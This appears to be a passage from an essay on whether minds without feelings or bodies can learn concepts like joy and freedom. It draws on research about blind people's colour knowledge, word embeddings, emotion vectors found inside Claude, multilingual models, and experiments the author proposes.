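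However, the system would want options only for the outcomes they could lead to. Lewis and Sullivan's babies were angry about losing control even when the music kept playing. A system that cared only about hearing the music would have no reason to object. The robot's empowerment is also the same whether a guard locks it in or a door jams, except where the guard might behave differently in future. To understand why people resent the guard more, the system would have to learn something about how people treat one another.

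Joy has a possible counterpart in artificial systems too. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) asked people how happy they were while they gambled for small amounts of money. Their happiness depended less on their total winnings than on whether recent results had been better than they expected. Many systems that learn by reinforcement calculate the same kind of difference between expected and actual reward, and use it to adjust their behaviour. A system that represented this difference could notice it rise when things go unexpectedly well, and a teacher could use that to explain part of what people mean by joy. But the calculation could take place without any feeling, and people also feel joy about things they fully expected, such as the birth of a healthy child.

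## Learning from words alone: blind people and language models

A person blind from birth has never seen red but grows up among people who talk about it. If she can still understand colour, someone who has never felt joy might be able to learn about joy from what others say. Language models are further from such experiences than she is, because they have no body.

### What blind people know about colour

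The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) reports that people blind from birth understand colour much as sighted people do. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found this by questioning 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. The result is nearly the opposite of a pessimistic view, which the article traces to John Locke, that a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

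*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes experiments in which nearly all the sighted participants said bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. The two groups were much more alike when they reasoned about colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, but not two books. When an object's colour served a purpose, as a stop sign's does, about half of each group explained it as a convention, and a quarter said it made the object easier to see.

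Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who wrongly thought polar bears were black but gave the sensible explanation that this would help them absorb heat.

The researchers also invented objects from a remote island, such as green gems that the islanders used for power, and asked whether the next gem would be green too. Blind and sighted people gave similar answers, though nobody could answer from memory. Both groups had learned general ideas about why things have colours and could apply them to something new. Similarly, a learner that had never felt joy might be wrong about which festivals people enjoy but still work out why a stranger would be delighted to find a lost child.

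However, blind people may know facts about colour without giving them the same importance as sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier research in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind since early life also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

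Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, studied how blind people work out what things look like. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Half were objects that benefit from having many colours, such as a book of fairy tales, and half were similar objects that don't, such as an instruction manual. Blind and sighted people's estimates correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.72 between two groups of sighted people. The blind participants often reasoned from what an object was for. One said that fairy tale books are usually for children, and that colours grab a child's attention.

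A version of GPT-4 trained only on text gave estimates that correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. But its differences within each pair, such as the fairy tale book minus the manual, correlated with those of blind people (0.60) and not clearly with those of sighted people (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness in partly different ways. With only 30 pairs, some of this pattern could be due to chance. GPT-4's explanations are also inconclusive. It justified its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one, so it may have copied the way people explain such answers.

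Colour is an imperfect comparison for joy. A friend can explain red to a blind person as an exciting colour because the blind person has felt excitement. A mind without any feelings could not use that explanation. People who cannot feel physical pain are a closer case, because they lack a feeling. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 of them in 2006. These people rated the pain in verbal descriptions about as highly as others did, but their ratings were lower and more varied for videos of accidents that did not show how the victims reacted. They had learned a great deal about pain from other people, but they also had other unpleasant feelings to compare it with.

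### How sentences carry the information

People associate colours with adjectives, such as red with hot and blue with cold. Armin Saysani and colleagues asked 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to rate nine colours on 17 scales of this kind. Some of the blind participants gave much the same ratings as the sighted ones, though the blind group varied more among themselves.

van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, tested whether ordinary English contains these associations. They used embeddings trained on several collections of English text. To find out how hot or cold a colour is, they calculated:

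Heat of red = cos(hot − cold, red)

Each word here stands for its list of numbers, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). The scores predicted both groups' ratings, but predicted sighted people's better. Embeddings from fiction worked best, even though a collection of web text was far larger. This may be because novels describe characters as turning blue with cold, green with jealousy and red with anger.

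The researchers then deleted sentences from the fiction and trained the program again. Deleting every sentence containing both a colour and one of the adjectives made almost no difference, so the associations did not depend on phrases like "red hot". In another version, they first asked students questions like "What is something that is red and fast?" and deleted every sentence containing one of the 242 most common answers. This weakened the associations sharply.

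Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, confirmed that the program learns mostly from indirect evidence. If some sentences contain "green tomatoes" and others contain "unripe tomatoes", it can connect "green" with "unripe" although the two words never occur together. Embeddings trained on fiction predicted people's associations better than GPT-4 did.

A learner could pick up a lot about freedom this way. Stories about birds leaving cages and prisoners leaving cells use many of the same verbs, even if nobody in them mentions freedom. The learner could similarly connect joy with good news, tears and embraces from stories about weddings and homecomings.

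### Which parts of a concept do models learn?

Words describe much more than colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all far less capable than the best current models.

Some of the scales concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Others concerned movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand or torso. A third group, which Xu and colleagues call non-sensorimotor, included valence, arousal and dominance. As a standard, the researchers used how closely one person's ratings matched another's. They then counted how often there was no sign that a model matched people less well than this:

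| Kind of scale | Examples | Comparisons in which the model met the human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | Valence, arousal, dominance | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Smell, touch, sensations inside the body | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Hand, foot, torso | 2 of 20 |

All four models did well on valence and arousal. A model's ratings on these scales typically matched a person's ratings more closely than another person's ratings did. This is not very surprising, because the instructions asked the models how arousing "human beings think" each word is. A model trained on text by millions of people should be good at predicting the typical answer, whereas any one person has some unusual opinions.

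Joy has features on both sides of this divide. Its pleasantness and excitement belong with the scales on which models did best. But joy can also involve a racing heart, which counts as a sensation inside the body, and an urge to jump up or hug someone, which involves movement. On sensations inside the body, three of the models matched people much less well than people matched each other, while GPT-4 did nearly as well as a person. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales related to vision. But a picture cannot show what a racing heart feels like, so GPT-4 may have learned about such sensations by making better use of text.

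Freedom seems to be mostly the kind of concept that models handle well. Nobody smells or tastes it, and the closest scale is dominance, which measures how much control a word makes people feel. But a model could rate "freedom" perfectly on every scale and still lack the concept. "Wealth" might get similar ratings for pleasantness and control, and none of the scales covers whether a contented slave is free.

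Models do much worse when nobody tells them which features to consider. In *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), 21 language models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and associations between words. They checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people did and relied more on verbal associations. For example, a model might respond to "adventure" with "journey" and "quest", while a person might remember being frightened on a mountain.

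People in that experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations, which may have lowered the match. But in a second experiment with other words and categories, the highest correlation was 0.37. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The models still knew something about feelings. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate how strongly words relate to emotion, morality, colour and 11 other things, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the ceiling when they gave ratings but only 32% when they made lists. They resemble the blind participants who could name the colours of vegetables but did not sort by colour. A model may explain joy well when asked, yet leave it out of an answer where a person would mention it first.

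### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, their employer. Researchers can record a model's internal activity as long lists of numbers while it reads or writes. An *emotion vector* is a direction in this activity that corresponds to one emotion concept.

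The researchers began with 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the activity from about the fiftieth word of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and calculated:

Emotion vector = average activity for one emotion − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as having characters and a plot. The researchers also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text.

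The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotion words. The "happy" vector was active when a user mentioned a daughter's first steps, although the message named no feeling. In another test, a user said he felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in response, even though the user still sounded cheerful.

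Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for the main ways in which the 171 vectors differed. The largest difference accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 of these emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, it correlated at 0.81 with valence. The second largest accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Valence and arousal were also the two dimensions that best explained how language families group emotion words.

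The researchers did not find this particularly surprising. They expect that simple word embeddings might show a similar structure. If so, the structure is more informative about how people write about emotions than about Claude. Valence and arousal also do little to separate joy from excitement, as in the evidence from human languages.

Unlike word embeddings, Claude makes choices. The researchers gave it every pair from a list of 64 activities and asked which it would prefer. They used its answers to score the activities with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71.

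To test whether the vectors affected the choices, the researchers added one of them to Claude's internal activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points would be chosen about 77% of the time over one that was previously its equal. Across 35 vectors, the effects closely followed the original correlations.

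Claude's concept of bliss is therefore connected to choosing, as ours is. But the connection could work without any feeling. Adding the vector might have made an activity look more attractive to Claude, much as the word "sun-ripened" can lead a diner to order the tomatoes. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything. They also found no sign of a lasting mood. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage, including the emotions of characters in a story.

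The vectors also suggest that Claude's concept of happiness may be specific to certain cultures. The words that the "happy" vector made most likely included "excited", "excitement" and "exciting". These seem closer to the upbeat ideal that Majid linked to Western cultures than to the calmer Eastern one. This is weak evidence, because Claude wrote the stories itself and one list of words cannot show how it would describe happiness in Chinese.

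### Two languages in one model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, compared how two smaller models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, process emotion words in English and Chinese. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of *features*, each ideally responding to one kind of content. For each of 26 emotions, such as joy, they collected up to ten words closely associated with it in each language and recorded which features those words activated.

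They then tried to predict how people had rated the valence and arousal of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. Features that emotion words activated in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together. Features that emotion words activated in neither language predicted them much less accurately. Predictions fitted to the ratings in one language were less accurate in the other, but still well above chance. Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

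Wu and colleagues interpret the shared features as the universal part of emotion and the loss of accuracy as the part that differs between languages. Both conclusions are plausible, but the shared features were not very selective. In one version of Gemma, the English emotion words activated 8,249 of about 16,000 features, and the Chinese words activated 7,947. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 4,000 features. Some of the features that neither set of words activated may have predicted badly because they rarely respond to single words of any kind. The loss of accuracy could also come partly from the ratings, since different people produced them for two separate databases.

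A model that learns two languages benefits from sharing features between them, because what it learns in one can help it read the other. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) traced this sharing in BLOOM, a small multilingual model, and found that the artificial neurons for a concept tended to match across languages that use the Latin alphabet. Related languages that share another script, such as Hindi and Marathi, formed separate clusters. People's ideas about joy presumably do not depend on their alphabet, so some of the sharing reflects how words are written.

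*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that brain activity in native speakers of three languages followed conceptual features that the languages share, and that features inside language models corresponded to them. One explanation it offers is that people lead similar lives. Many cultures have similar families, for example, and so may arrive at similar concepts of a parent. Similar lives would help explain a shared concept of joy, and perhaps of being held back, but the explanation applies less well to freedom of the press.

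Research on multilingual models often uses vocabulary that leaves out concepts like freedom and joy. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) studies a model that translates among 200 languages, using the Swadesh list, which linguists designed to cover basic meanings such as "water" and "hand". The list includes neither freedom nor joy, though longer versions include "laugh". Because the model was trained on translations, it would also be poor evidence about whether *ziyou* means "freedom".

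### Do separately trained models agree?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that capable AI models are converging on the same internal representation of the world, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They compared models trained on images with models trained on text, using pictures and their captions. If the hypothesis is right, two pictures that are close neighbours in an image model should have captions that are close neighbours in a language model. Better language models matched the image models more closely, but the best match scored only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

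Even full agreement about pictures would show little about freedom. A photograph of a dog can match its caption because the same dog caused both. Freedom depends on what people would be allowed to do, so no object in a photograph connects the picture to the word in this way.

Several later studies suggest that agreement depends on training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how far English and Chinese versions of a sentence activate the same concepts in a model. GPT-2, trained mainly on English, showed almost no overlap beyond chance, while Llama and Qwen, trained on many languages, showed more. The study presents this as evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, and the result does rule out the idea that concepts align regardless of training data. But GPT-2 had learned hardly any Chinese, and a person who cannot read Chinese would also fail to connect the two sentences.

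*From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for the same concepts in Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The relations between concepts were fairly similar in all three models, but the words connected with each concept differed somewhat. International agreements were connected more with "mutual" and "joint" in Qwen, with "agree", "common" and part of a German word for "common" in Llama, and with forms of "collaborate" in Gemma. If freedom followed the same pattern, it might be near rights and far from slavery in every model, but connected more with choice in one and with national independence in another. English "freedom" and Polish *wolność* differ in a similar way.

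*Double Trouble* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of a second language. The study trained 40 models from scratch, some on English alone and the others on English and one of eight other languages. It aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. Even two English-only models differ, because training starts from random numbers. But in all 32 comparisons, adding a second language shifted the English concepts more than a new random start did.

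So the concepts a model uses in English depend partly on the rest of its training text. English can also influence a model's answers in other languages. When Kwon and colleagues had language models rate emotions in Korean, the ratings still matched those of English speakers better than those of Korean speakers. English makes up most of the training text of many models, so a concept of joy that seems universal in a model may be the English concept applied to every language.

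Models can also agree with each other and be wrong. In Chlapanis and colleagues' listing task, models from different companies matched each other far better than they matched people. The companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so this is the kind of convergence that Kulveit expects to disappear when the data or design changes.

### Models that start with human concepts

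All of these models learned from human writing. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, 2026) argues that anyone who learns a language receives "a treasure trove of culturally evolved abstractions". Earlier generations worked out which distinctions were worth naming, so a child or a model does not have to discover them. This would explain why a machine without a body can learn so much about joy, but it leaves open whether the machine would have formed the concept on its own.

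Blind people's knowledge of colour has the same limitation, because they learn it from people who can see. A community in which nobody had ever seen would have no reason to invent the word "red". If joy is like colour, a mind without feelings could learn about it from us, but a civilisation of such minds might never think of it. Freedom may be different, since any creature with goals can be kept from reaching them and so might develop the idea without us.

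### Removing values from the training text

The experiments on colour suggest a better test. Researchers could delete every sentence containing "freedom", "liberty", "free" and similar words, train a model on what remains, and teach it an invented word, "talu", from a handful of examples. They could then ask the model whether "talu" applies to a villager kept in her valley by a mountain, a villager kept there by a border guard, and a contented slave. They would need to compare its answers with those of two other models, one trained on the full text and one trained on text with the same number of sentences removed at random, since a model learns less from less text.

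Researchers could repeat the experiment with new words for joy, containers and chivalry. If the model learned "talu", the new word for freedom, almost as quickly as the word for a container, the concept of freedom would be easy to rebuild from ordinary descriptions of human life. If it needed as much help as it did with chivalry, freedom would seem much more tied to a particular culture.

Deleting the words would probably not be enough. The colour associations survived when researchers removed the direct evidence, because so much indirect evidence remained. Similarly, a novel can make tyranny hateful without using the word "freedom". A stricter experiment would remove passages that praise or blame anyone for obeying, escaping or giving orders. This would come closer to testing whether a value word follows a pattern in neutral descriptions, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith claimed. It would be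 very hard to do, because a program would have to detect approval in millions of books. The remaining text might also be mostly manuals and physics.

Another approach is to limit a model to one culture's texts. For example, researchers could train one model on Chinese writing from before the nineteenth-century translations of European political works, and another on English writing from the same centuries. They could then check whether the first model has a concept of doing as one wants, and whether it represents this as a fault, as the mother in the old ballad did. The design in *Double Trouble* would be useful here, because repeating the training with different random starts shows how much models disagree by chance. The contrasts tested could include pairs like "obedient" and "free", or "admirable" and "selfish".

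The two collections would differ in more than culture. If one contained mostly poems and official histories and the other mostly sermons and newspapers, the models might differ because of genre rather than culture. Training two English models on different genres would show how large that effect is. Many small languages, including those whose speakers had the least contact with Europe, have far too little written text to train a capable model.

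Only a system that had never read human text could show which concepts a mind forms on its own. Researchers could train one by trial and error in a simulated world, then use Sofroniew and colleagues' method for finding emotion concepts to look for a concept of being hindered. They would average the system's internal activity when something blocks it, subtract its overall average activity, and test whether the resulting vector responds to new kinds of obstacle. They could also check whether anything inside the system distinguishes a jammed door from one that another agent is holding shut. For joy, they could look for a vector that responds whenever things go better than expected, whatever the cause, and test whether it affects choices unrelated to that cause. They would have to repeat these tests with different rewards and worlds, because a system trained in surroundings like ours might share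 our concepts for that reason alone.
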